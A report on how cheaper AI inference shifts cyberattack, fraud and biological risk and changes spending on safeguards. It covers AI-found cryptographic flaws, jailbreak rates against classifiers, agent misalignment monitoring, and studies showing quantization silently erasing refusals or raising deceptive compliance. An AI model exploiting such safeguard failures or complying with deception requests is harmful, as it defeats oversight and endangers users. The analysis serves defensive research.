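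Mythos Preview did most of the research behind the attack on HAWK. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's structure would make a faster attack possible, but, as QNu Labs explains, nobody had established whether HAWK had this symmetry until the model showed that it did. For the smallest version, which serves as a challenge for researchers, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 operations to 2^38. At a billion operations a second, the time falls from 585 years to under five minutes. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and the attack doesn't work on other candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) put the usage cost at about $100,000 over 60 hours.

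Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its publication on 28 July, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK, which some of the university's researchers helped to design, as experimental. No bank or government had to replace it. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) calls the episode good news because the evaluation process worked as intended. Entrust sells security products, but its assessment seems right.

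An intelligence agency could have found the same weakness, kept quiet and waited for the world to adopt HAWK. A price of $100,000 would not have stopped the agency, but few university groups can spend that much on checking a single candidate, so cheaper inference probably helps defenders more in this kind of work. If the cost of such a search fell 5-fold to 13-fold in a year, like the cost of reaching a benchmark score, the search would cost $8,000 to $20,000. Reviewers also have to pay for searches that find nothing, so if a model could find a weakness in one candidate in ten, each discovery would cost about $1 million at the 2026 price and $80,000 to $200,000 a year later.

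HAWK is a favourable case for defenders because they could abandon it without disrupting users. A weakness in a signature method that millions of devices already used would be much harder to remove.

### Whether attacks have become more common

If cheap, capable models had already made attacks more worthwhile, more ordinary people should be suffering them. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (2026), Falkman Olsson and Edelman compared polls of American adults that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos carried out in June and September 2026, after Anthropic had launched its Claude Fable 5 model. They found no detectable increase in the share of people who had experienced a cyber incident.

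This is relevant evidence, because small targets are exactly what falling costs should bring into range. But polls like these can miss a moderate rise. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a later poll with the same Ipsos panel, had 2,015 respondents. Suppose each of the two earlier polls was about as large and 10% of people in the first reported an incident. The margin of error on the difference would then be

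1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 2,015) = 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points

A rise from 10% to 11.5% would mean almost 4 million more American victims, and the polls would probably not have detected it.

The period was also short. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only in August, and criminals need time to start using a new tool. The polls didn't cover companies or other countries, and people often don't know that someone has stolen their data.

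Counts of reported attacks give a different impression. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists attacks in which AI played a stated or credibly suspected part:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did much of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

If attacks continue at the 2026 rate, the year would end with about 200, two and a half times as many as in 2025. The share in which AI worked alone or with partial supervision rose from 16% to 45%.

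The database counts published reports, so it also grows when companies and journalists look harder for signs of AI. Only 57 of its 289 cases come from two or more independent publishers. Criminals may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, which would raise the count of AI cases without adding victims. The change in AI's share of the work is somewhat better evidence than the total, since extra attention alone wouldn't obviously favour cases where AI did more of the work, though reporters may find those cases more interesting.

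A much steeper estimate circulated in November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeated a social media post that cited a "Rand Group" for a rise from 3,500 incidents a year to almost 10,000. The post didn't define an incident or give a counting method, so the figure deserves little weight.

Epoch AI (2026) tracks serious entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of security flaws, and found a spike in July 2026. It attributes the spike partly to better tools and partly to more people looking for flaws. Before Mythos Preview, the record was roughly 490 serious entries a month. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, its programme to give selected defenders early access to its strongest models, has found over 10,000 serious flaws, more than 20 months' worth at the old record rate. Defenders may have found the listed flaws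 before attackers did, so a higher count is compatible with greater safety.

Software flaws have become the most common way for attackers to get in, according to Verizon's study of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, cited in the law firm Clyde & Co's briefing *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Attackers used flaws in 31% of the breaches and stolen passwords or similar credentials in 13%. Many of these breaches presumably happened before the strongest models of 2026 appeared, so AI may have had little to do with the change. The rising share of breaches that involve software flaws also doesn't mean that the number of such breaches rose.

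### Fraud

Making a fraudster's first message even cheaper would change little, because fraudsters could contact people cheaply long before language models existed. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) attributes billions of dollars in losses to the low cost of reaching people, poorly regulated payment services and leaked personal data. According to AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), most Americans already get at least one suspicious message a day.

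The conversation that follows used to take human labour. Suppose a romance scam needs 300 messages from the fraudster. A worker who spends a minute on each and earns $2 an hour costs $10. At GLM-5.3-Flash's price of $0.15 per million input tokens, a model that rereads an average of 10,000 tokens before each reply costs about 46 cents. If a successful scam brings in $500, the worker has to succeed once in 50 conversations to cover the cost, and the model about once in 1,090.

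In this example, most of the possible saving comes from replacing the worker, which saves $9.54 per conversation. A further tenfold fall in the price of AI would save another 41 cents. That would still make less promising victims worth pursuing, if the fraudster could find enough people willing to talk and a way to collect the money.

Surveys don't clearly show whether fraud has grown. Consumer Reports (2025) found that one American in ten had lost money to a digital scam, the same as the year before, although text-message scams had increased. Its 2026 figure was 17%, but this came from a different survey and included victims who had got their money back, so the two figures may not be comparable. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, which campaigns for better online security, reported that the share of respondents who had been victims of cybercrime rose over five years to a record 44% in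 2025. It blames AI for making criminals faster and more convincing, but the rise began before capable models were widely available, so AI can't be the only cause.

The measured share of people who are scam victims depends heavily on how a survey defines a victim. Pew Research Center (2025) asked about six kinds of online scam and attack, including fraudulent card charges and goods that never arrived, and found that 32% of American adults had experienced at least one in the past year. A researcher looking for an effect of AI would have to repeat the same question over time, and preferably separate the scams that need long conversations from the rest.

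### Biological misuse

The attacker's profit calculation does not apply well to biological weapons, because people who want to cause mass death are not usually seeking profit. Cost still limits what they can attempt, but inference is probably a small part of it. If a group needs $50,000 for equipment and materials and $100 for inference, a tenfold fall in the price of inference lowers the total by less than 0.2%. The group also needs practical skill and access to dangerous organisms.

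The available evidence concerns what models will answer. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models tested for comparison. Weaker safeguards make advice easier to get, whatever its price. The finding does not show whether the advice would help a beginner succeed in a laboratory.

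Attack records can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be consistent with either a constant risk or a doubled one. Controlled laboratory studies and checks on who orders materials would be more useful than price data for this risk.

### Why defenders might gain more

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most optimistic case. It explains that the software industry used to consider it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw, so it aimed to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Cheap inference undermines this strategy by making attacks cheaper.

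Mozilla believes defenders can now do better by finding flaws first. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports the reasoning of Mozilla's Holley. When machines missed many flaws that people could find, an attacker could spend months of expensive human work finding one. If machines can find nearly everything that people can, defenders can remove those flaws cheaply and the attacker loses this advantage. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* adds that the model covered an important part of the browser that older automated testing had rarely reached.

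An invented program with 100 flaws shows when the argument works. The defender scans it first and fixes whatever the scan finds. An attacker then scans what is left with an equally good tool, and each scan has the same independent chance of finding any given flaw:

| Chance of finding a given flaw | Defender fixes | Attacker then finds | Attacker finds if the defender did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
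| 10% | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 99 |

If cheaper inference lets both sides search more thoroughly for flaws, attackers gain at first, but careful defenders gain later. Defenders who do nothing keep getting worse off. Because an attacker may need only one flaw, a defender is fairly safe only near the bottom of the table.

Two scans by the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which leaves fewer for the attacker than the table suggests. But programmers keep adding code, which brings new flaws, so the defender has to keep scanning. Cheaper inference makes that easier to afford.

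The results suggest that Firefox had not reached the bottom row by autumn 2026. Anthropic calls it one of the best-tested open-source projects in the world. Mozilla's engineers had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in it, but a cheaper and weaker model still broke into six later versions.

### Why attackers might gain more

A defender who finds a flaw also has to get the repair to users, and every published repair gives attackers a hint about the flaw. So finding many flaws in a short time can increase the danger for anyone who updates late. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If programmers publish fixes at random moments and each fix goes out with the next weekly update, users are exposed for an average of about 1.8 days when an attack takes 48 hours to build, and about 3 days when it takes 12 hours. Exposure can last longer, because some fixes wait more than a week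 and some people ignore updates for months.

Cheaper inference could lengthen this exposure by letting an attacker run many attempts in parallel and use the first that works. Defenders can respond without buying inference. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster. Secrecy helps less if models can read compiled programs as well as source code, as Anthropic's Windows tests suggest they can. Bogaart and colleagues note that phones and routers have patch gaps too, and they expect such attacks to increase as open-weight models improve.

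Small organisations are worst placed. The blogger ppb1701 gives the example of LibreWolf, Waterfox and other browsers that volunteers build from Firefox's code. Many people chose these browsers because they care about security. But the developers had no access to Glasswing, and their users aren't protected until the developers find time to merge Mozilla's fixes.

GLM-5.3's low price helps such projects as well as their attackers. Glasswing members pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, about 18 and 28 times GLM-5.3's prices. A volunteer project that could never have hired a security team may be able to spend $1,000 on a scan. Somebody then has to check the findings and write and test fixes, which costs far more than the tokens if the project has to pay for that work.

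AISI sees the months before open-weight models catch up as a chance for defenders with early access to act, but limits on access don't always keep others out. The Next Web reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, by guessing its web address at an outside supplier.

The evidence so far suggests that large software makers that scan constantly and update automatically can probably benefit from cheap inference, though this takes time, as it did for Firefox. Organisations that patch slowly are likely to lose. Which group matters more depends on how much of the world's important software each group has, and nobody seems to have measured that.

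### Data that would settle the question

Comparing victims by size would be the most direct test of whether cheaper inference makes more attacks profitable. If it does, the typical loss per victim should fall while the number of victims rises, with most of the increase among households and small firms. If attackers mainly benefit from new abilities, losses at large companies should grow too. Insurers and police forces have some of these figures, but many victims never report small losses, so these would have to be counted consistently.

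Researchers could also measure how quickly users install fixes and how quickly attackers exploit the flaws. For each serious flaw, they would need the dates when the fix became public, when the first attack appeared and when most users had installed the fix. Separate figures for hospitals, small firms and large technology companies would show who is falling behind. Attackers are gaining if the first attacks come sooner and sooner after a fix is published while installation takes as long as before.

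Finally, someone could repeat the Firefox experiment at several budgets, such as $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per version, and give a defending team the same sums to find and fix flaws beforehand. If the attackers' success barely changed between $100 and $10,000, further price falls would matter little for this kind of attack. If the defenders' spending stopped most attacks at every budget, Mozilla's optimism would be much better supported. The test should include a project with few programmers, because Firefox has far more people to fix its flaws than most software does.

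## Whether savings go into safeguards or into more use

When inference gets cheaper, a provider can lower its prices, keep the savings as profit, or spend them on safeguards such as filters and tests. The optimistic view of cheaper inference holds only if some of the savings go into safeguards. Lower prices encourage people to use models more, which can cancel out the savings and creates more chances for something to go wrong.

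### How use responds to price

Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, then

new use ÷ old use = (old price ÷ new price)^*e*

With an elasticity of 1.2, a tenfold price fall multiplies use by 10^1.2, or about 16. Each unit costs a tenth as much, so total spending rises about 1.6 times. Other elasticities give these results:

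| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 0.16 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |

Economists call the extra use rebound. When the elasticity is above 1, rebound exceeds the saving. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

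If use grows 16-fold, the number of chips needed depends on why the price fell. If each chip now produces ten times as many tokens, sellers need only 1.6 times as many chips. If sellers have merely accepted thinner margins, they need 16 times as many.

Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees the Jevons paradox at work in AI. The article cited Silicon Data's token expenditure index as evidence that spending had doubled since late 2025. But Phillips describes that index as an average price per million tokens, so its rise seems to show that customers had moved to more expensive models. Total spending may have grown by more or less than the index did.

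### Estimates of the elasticity

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, so differences in model quality can't distort the result. A host that charged 1% less sold about 1.1% more tokens, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.5%. OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheap hosts automatically, so customers didn't choose all of that extra use.

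Much of the business a host gains by cutting its price comes from other hosts, so the gain is not by itself evidence of a Jevons effect. Suppose ten hosts each sell 100 tokens, and one of them cuts its price by 10%. It sells 12 more tokens, 10 of which its rivals lose, so the market grows from 1,000 tokens to 1,002. If all ten hosts made the same cut, the market would grow by about 2%, an elasticity of 0.2. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that falling prices raise total spending in the short run. They leave open a larger effect over several years because firms need time to decide how to use the models.

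Two later estimates for OpenRouter are lower still. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, groups each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and finds an average elasticity of 0.78. That figure depends on a guess about the size of the market outside OpenRouter, and a smaller guess raises it to 1.10. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model version.

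Zhang and colleagues give a reason to think their elasticity estimate is too low. Expensive models may have advantages that the data don't capture, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. An elasticity below 1 is also hard to reconcile with profit-maximising sellers, because such a seller could raise its price, serve fewer tokens and take in more money. Sellers may, however, be holding prices down to win customers.

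All three estimates include customers who switch between products, so the short-run elasticity of the whole market is probably well below 1.

A jump in use is easy to misread, as a sale in the summer of 2026 shows. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a half-price sale of two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August. Together with OpenAI's own price cuts, the sale made Terra 60% cheaper and Luna 90% cheaper than before for most of that time. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Taken at face value, those figures imply price elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1.

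But about three quarters of Terra and Luna's gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors, and most of the rest came from other OpenAI models. The two models had also launched less than three weeks before the sale, so their use would have grown anyway. When the sale ended, their prices doubled, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale. The models were still catching on, and that growth outweighed the effect of the price increase.

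### A year of growth

Over longer periods, use has grown much faster than prices have fallen. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the marketplace processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November 2026, 25 times as many as the year before, while spending rose 9-fold. Between early January and late November, the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold and the average price fell by 84%. If the fall in price had caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.2.

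The fall in price can't have caused all of the growth in use, because agents improved a great deal in the same months. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. The spread of agents also lowered the average price, because most of their input is cached and uncached input costs nearly eight times as much. OpenRouter calculates that the price for agents fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early January to 12 cents in November. For people using models directly, the price only halved, from 82 cents to 41.

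OpenRouter is a small, unusual part of the market, used by software developers who like to switch models. Its weekly volume grew almost 14,000-fold between February 2024 and October 2026, but Zhang and colleagues found that it grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports across all its products.

In July, Hale (2026) reported in *Today, the token economy is emerging* that China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, after a thousandfold increase. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company's model services were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* that much of Google's volume comes from its own search engine and office software.

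This kind of use doesn't depend on what customers will pay per token. Someone who searches the web pays nothing for an AI summary, and Google decides whether to produce one. If a summary costs 1 cent and brings in half a cent of advertising, Google loses money on it. If the cost falls to a tenth of a cent, Google can profitably add one to every search. Cheaper serving can therefore raise use suddenly, once a feature costs less than it earns.

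### Two months of flat spending

Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, told Phillips that companies on its platform used more tokens in August and September 2026 while their spending stayed flat, which Ramp had never seen before. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* suggests that volume may be growing too slowly to make up for falling prices. Spending on OpenRouter has also lagged behind use since early October.

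If only the price had changed, flat spending would mean an elasticity of exactly 1. But demand was probably growing for other reasons. Suppose the average price fell by 30% over the two months and use rose by 43%, which leaves spending unchanged. If use would have grown by 20% at the old price, the price fall accounts for only 19% more use, and the elasticity is about 0.5. The average price also fell because companies steered staff towards cheaper models, so some of the change came from decisions to economise rather than from price cuts.

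Two months is also too short to prove much. Ramp points out that many engineers take holidays in August, and its early figures often change as late transactions arrive. It first estimated July spending per employee at the top 1% of firms to be about $7,400, then raised this to about $8,000. Its August figure was $7,205, 9.7% lower than the revised July figure. If August were revised upward by the same amount, the fall would shrink to about 2%.

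Companies may respond slowly to lower prices for ordinary reasons, such as annual budgets, and spend more once they find new uses for cheap tokens. Over most of 2026, the combination of lower prices and better models clearly raised total spending on OpenRouter. It is not known whether lower prices alone would have done so.

### Room for more agents

The supply of chips would allow much more use of AI. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, Stewart reports an estimate by Jason Li of Epoch that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. Working nonstop, they would put in as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. On a cheaper model, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents.

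These figures estimate how many agents the chips could run rather than predict how many will. Epoch leaves open whether anyone will want so many, and developers will need some of the chips for training. The limit could also rise, because it depends on how much memory each agent uses. Halving that memory would roughly double the number of agents the same chips could run.

### Safer uses, but more of them

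More activity can raise total risk even if each use becomes safer, because

expected harm = number of uses × average harm per use

Suppose a provider's models do a billion jobs a year, and each job causes an average of a tenth of a cent of harm, or $1 million in total. The price then falls tenfold and the number of jobs rises to 16 billion, as in the first example. Even if better safeguards cut the harm per job by 75%, the total rises to $4 million. To keep it at $1 million, safeguards would have to cut the harm per job by about 94%.

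Token counts overstate the growth in risk. In November, agents sent 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter but made only 21% of the requests, because they reread so much of their own work. A 25-fold increase in tokens therefore means a smaller increase in opportunities for harm. But an agent that can send email and change files may do more damage in one job than a chatbot does in one answer.

Where the new use comes from also matters. If a price cut draws customers from a host with no filters to a provider that has them, the provider's usage grows while total harm falls. The new uses may also bring benefits, including the defensive scans discussed earlier. Society might reasonably accept more everyday harms, such as errors and petty fraud, in return for much more useful work.

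That trade looks much worse for rare disasters. If 100 million agents each finish ten jobs a day, and one job in a billion goes catastrophically wrong, there will be one catastrophe a day on average. With 2 billion agents, there will be 20. A failure rate this low may seem negligible, but it can be intolerable at that scale, and a test of 10,000 jobs would almost certainly not detect it.

### What filters cost

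Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on the downsides of safeguards. Its first Constitutional Classifiers were separate models that screened Claude's inputs and outputs, trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Exstill* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed for inference by 23.7%.

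*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic estimated such overheads. The researchers took 1,000 random exchanges from the Claude website and counted the tokens each classifier would read and write. Writing tokens costs more than reading them. A general-purpose model that reasons about an exchange before giving a verdict has to write out its reasoning, while Anthropic's trained output classifier returns a score without writing anything.

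Anthropic's newer system does most of its checking with a probe, a very small classifier that reads numbers the main model has already calculated while producing its answer. Only exchanges that the probe finds suspicious go on to a separate classifier. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), this arrangement resisted jailbreaks better than the small separate classifier did alone, and took a hundredth of the computing. The average cost is roughly

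cost of the probe + share of exchanges passed on × cost of the second check

If the second check costs 20% as much as the answer and 5% of exchanges need it, it adds 1% to the bill. Anthropic reports about the same added cost for its system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. False alarms also became rarer. Over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

The roughly 24-fold fall from 23.7% to about 1% must come mainly from better filter design, because cheaper serving does not change the percentage. However, the two figures describe different systems and partly different traffic.

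Stating a filter's cost as a percentage of the model's cost can also be misleading when models get cheaper. A filter that costs 10 cents per million tokens adds 1% to the cost of a model that costs $10 per million tokens, but 50% to the cost of one that costs 20 cents. Small, cheap models could therefore be the hardest to protect with separate filters. Probes largely avoid this problem because they reuse the model's own calculations.

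The two generations of filters differ greatly in cost. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went on serving customers, which is only a guess, a 1% overhead would cost about $50 million a quarter and a 23.7% overhead nearly $1.2 billion.

### Checks that reason

Filters mostly look for dangerous content. Checking whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or exceeding its instructions takes more computing, because the check has to follow a long series of actions. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its publicly deployed Astra models for signs of such misalignment, and according to *Exstill*, the company describes the amount of computing required as significant.

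OpenAI also has a model called Safety Reasoner, which reasons about whether content breaks a policy. If a monitor as large as the main model writes 300 tokens of reasoning about a 1,000-token answer, it adds about 30% to the cost of decoding, before counting what the monitor has to read. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner assesses. It also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, but a harmful answer can then reach the user before the check is finished.

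Cost limits the use of safeguards like Safety Reasoner, and cheaper decoding should help. At a tenth of the price, a provider could have Safety Reasoner check ten times as many exchanges for the same money. The provider could also have the main model reason more about a request before answering it. More reasoning gives the model more chances to detect a hidden purpose, but a prompt that has misled the model may also mislead its reasoning, so a separate check still has some value.

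Human review doesn't get cheaper as inference does. If a provider handles a billion requests a day and sends one in 100,000 to a person, its staff must read 10,000 cases a day. With 16 billion requests they must read 160,000, at the same wages. After such a large rebound in use, human reviewers may be the scarcest part of the system. The provider then has to hire many more of them, leave more cases to machines or raise the threshold for sending a case to a person.

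### What testing costs

Testing a model before release is a fixed expense, so the cost per job falls as use grows. A $10 million programme of tests costs a cent per job if the model does a billion jobs and a tenth of a cent if it does ten billion. The computing for tests also looks affordable for the biggest developers. A thousand investigations at $100,000 each, the cost of the HAWK search, would come to about 1% of Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing. Staff and outside experts would add to that.

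Delaying a release for testing probably costs a developer more than the tests do. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter shrinks by about 7% a week, mainly because competitors release better models. Their results imply that if a developer spends four extra weeks on testing while its competitors carry on, its model would start with a market share about 24% smaller than it could have had. For a model that would have earned $1 billion, that is a loss of about $240 million, many times the cost of the tests. OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually easily, so the loss elsewhere would probably be smaller.

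Cheaper inference could shorten the delay by letting testers run more copies of a test at once, but laboratory studies and expert review would still take as long as before. In Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model, evaluation and safety work are part of the fixed cost of each release, and developers wait for bigger improvements when that cost is higher. Cheaper testing would therefore encourage more frequent releases, and testing each one would use up some of the saving.

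### Whether competition leaves room for safeguards

The elasticities give a rough estimate of how much business a seller would lose by adding safeguards. If a company that hosts an open-weight model passes the cost of a filter on to its customers, the elasticity of 1.11 between hosts implies that a filter that adds 1% to the price loses it about 1% of its business, while one that adds 23.7% loses it about 21%. A host would have good reason to leave out the more expensive filter unless the law or its customers required one, but cost is a poor reason to leave out the cheaper one.

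Wrongly refused requests can drive customers away too. At a billion harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% means 500,000 annoyed users or interrupted jobs. Kharazian told Phillips that when a new model appears, billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another within a month. Developers therefore have reason to worry about wrongful refusals.

A provider could pay for better protection with a small part of its savings. If the cost of a job falls from 10 cents to 5, a tenth of the saving is half a cent. Spending that on checks would pay for ten times as much as a filter that costs 1% of the job's new cost, and the provider could still lower its price by 4.5 cents.

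In July 2026 OpenAI said that better models, serving software and agent tools had produced savings, which it was passing on to customers. It cut the prices of Luna and Terra and introduced a fast mode that runs the larger Sol model at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. Sol had contributed to the savings by rewriting low-level code, which cut the cost of serving by 20%. The announcement doesn't mention spending any of the savings on safeguards.

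OpenAI still spent something on safeguards, since its monitoring of Astra takes significant computing, whichever budget covers it. Anthropic's newer filters cut computing overhead from 23.7% to 1%, so the same chips can answer about 22% more requests. Anthropic could instead have kept the overhead at the old level and run many more checks on each exchange. A fall in the share of computing spent on safeguards can therefore mean better filters or weaker protection. To tell which, outsiders would also need to know how often harmful requests still get through.

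## What the efficiency methods do to safety and privacy

A developer tests a model before releasing it, but a host may then run it with fewer bits per number, shared caches and large batches. Only some of these methods change the model's answers. Some let outsiders learn something about users' conversations.

### Exact and approximate methods

An exact method leaves the probability of every possible next token unchanged. Standard speculative decoding, with the acceptance rule described earlier, is exact however poor the small model's guesses are. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that reusing a cached prompt is also exact, because the stored results are what the chip would otherwise recompute. Quantization is approximate because it changes the numbers the model calculates with. A form of speculative decoding that accepted near misses to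 save time would also be approximate.

An exact method preserves the behaviour of the model that is running, which may not be the model the developer tested. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, ran speculative decoding with a Qwen model whose cache they had reduced to 4-bit precision. The model's refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero. The speed and the share of accepted guesses still looked normal, so an operator who monitored only those would have missed the change.

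### Why fewer bits can weaken refusals

Earlier research traced refusals largely to a single direction in a model's internal activations and to the first few tokens of its reply. A rounding error that hardly affects the model's general ability can therefore change whether it refuses.

Xu and colleagues explain one way this happens. Suppose a 4-bit cache uses the same scale for two channels (fixed positions in the lists of keys and values). One channel ranges from −100 to 100 and the other from −5 to 5. The 16 available values, spaced evenly across the wider range, are 13.3 apart, so every number in the narrow channel rounds to −6.7 or 6.7 and keeps only its sign. If the model's refusals depend on the narrow channel, it may lose them while keeping most of its other abilities. Giving the narrow channel its own scale would put the values 0.67 apart and prevent most of the damage.

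In tests on 11 models, the cache size, in bits, at which refusals collapsed varied widely. Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals collapsed with a 6-bit cache, while Gemma-2-9B's did not collapse even at 3 bits. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. In vLLM, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one. Quality scores, such as those DeepSeek published for its 4-bit cache, can't rule out this kind of loss.

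Xu and colleagues also offer a remedy, which gives finer scales or full precision to the layers that need them. Finding those layers takes about 35 minutes on one chip. The remedy recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals and slowed the model by less than 1%.

### Tests of quantized parameters

The most reassuring result on quantizing parameters comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares three versions of an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The 16-bit version refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the 8-bit version 89.7% and the 4-bit version 88.5%. Answers to harmless requests didn't get worse either. At the same speed per user, the 4-bit version produced six times as many tokens per chip as the 16-bit one. However, Reflection AI was testing its own product and had quantized it carefully. It reduced only the experts to 4 bits and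 chose the scales using long sample sessions.

Smaller models have done worse after quantization. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of the copies, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. Seven of those ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Yet *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that the same two methods left Gemma-7B's share of safe answers within a percentage point of the original 92.9%.

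An experiment by Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, helps explain why such results conflict. Kaya made 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters:

- Qwen2.5-3B became easier to push. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the model continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It had not become better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.
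- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then gave the first two models shuffled or random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors. On average, these changed behaviour very little. Reversing the sign of the real errors seemed to shift each model's behaviour in the opposite direction, although neither result was significant by itself. The shift therefore depends on the specific rounding errors in each copy. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently, so a host can't rely on somebody else's test of another copy.

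Some of the reported losses may also come from poor measurement. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A common way to count refusals is to search replies for set phrases, but their first list of phrases missed one model family's refusals because those models wrote "can't" and similar words with a curly apostrophe. With the list corrected, they found that refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After calibrating against human labels, they put the rise in harmful compliance at only 2.6 points.

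| Study | Models | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | One, 501 billion parameters | Refusals up 0.8 points | Refusals down 0.4 points |
| Kadadekar | Six, up to about 7 billion | Refusals changed by 2.6 points at most | Largest change between 3 and 57 points, depending on the method |
| Kaya | Three, 3 to 4 billion | No significant change | One easier to push, one more cautious, one unchanged |
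| Abbas and colleagues | Eight, under 2 billion | One model refused 10 points more | Harmful compliance up 2.6 points on average |

Storing parameters in 8 bits is usually harmless, while storing them in 4 bits can be harmless or very damaging. Large models may tolerate rounding better, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single company's test of its own model.

### Truthfulness and bias

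Quantized models mostly keep their knowledge of what is true. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that nearly all the 4-bit models it tested did well on plain true-or-false statements, but often gave false answers when prompts encouraged deception.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a similar split in Qwen3-4B. At 4 bits, the model's score on a test of common misconceptions barely changed, but its compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. With 300 prompts per version, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the rise is probably real. Compliance also rose by 4 points at 8 bits, but that could be chance.

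A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, appeared to fulfil 78% of unsafe requests at 4 bits, compared with 57% before. But 42% of its replies had become repetitive nonsense, so the model had broken down in general and the rise overstates how much useful help it gave.

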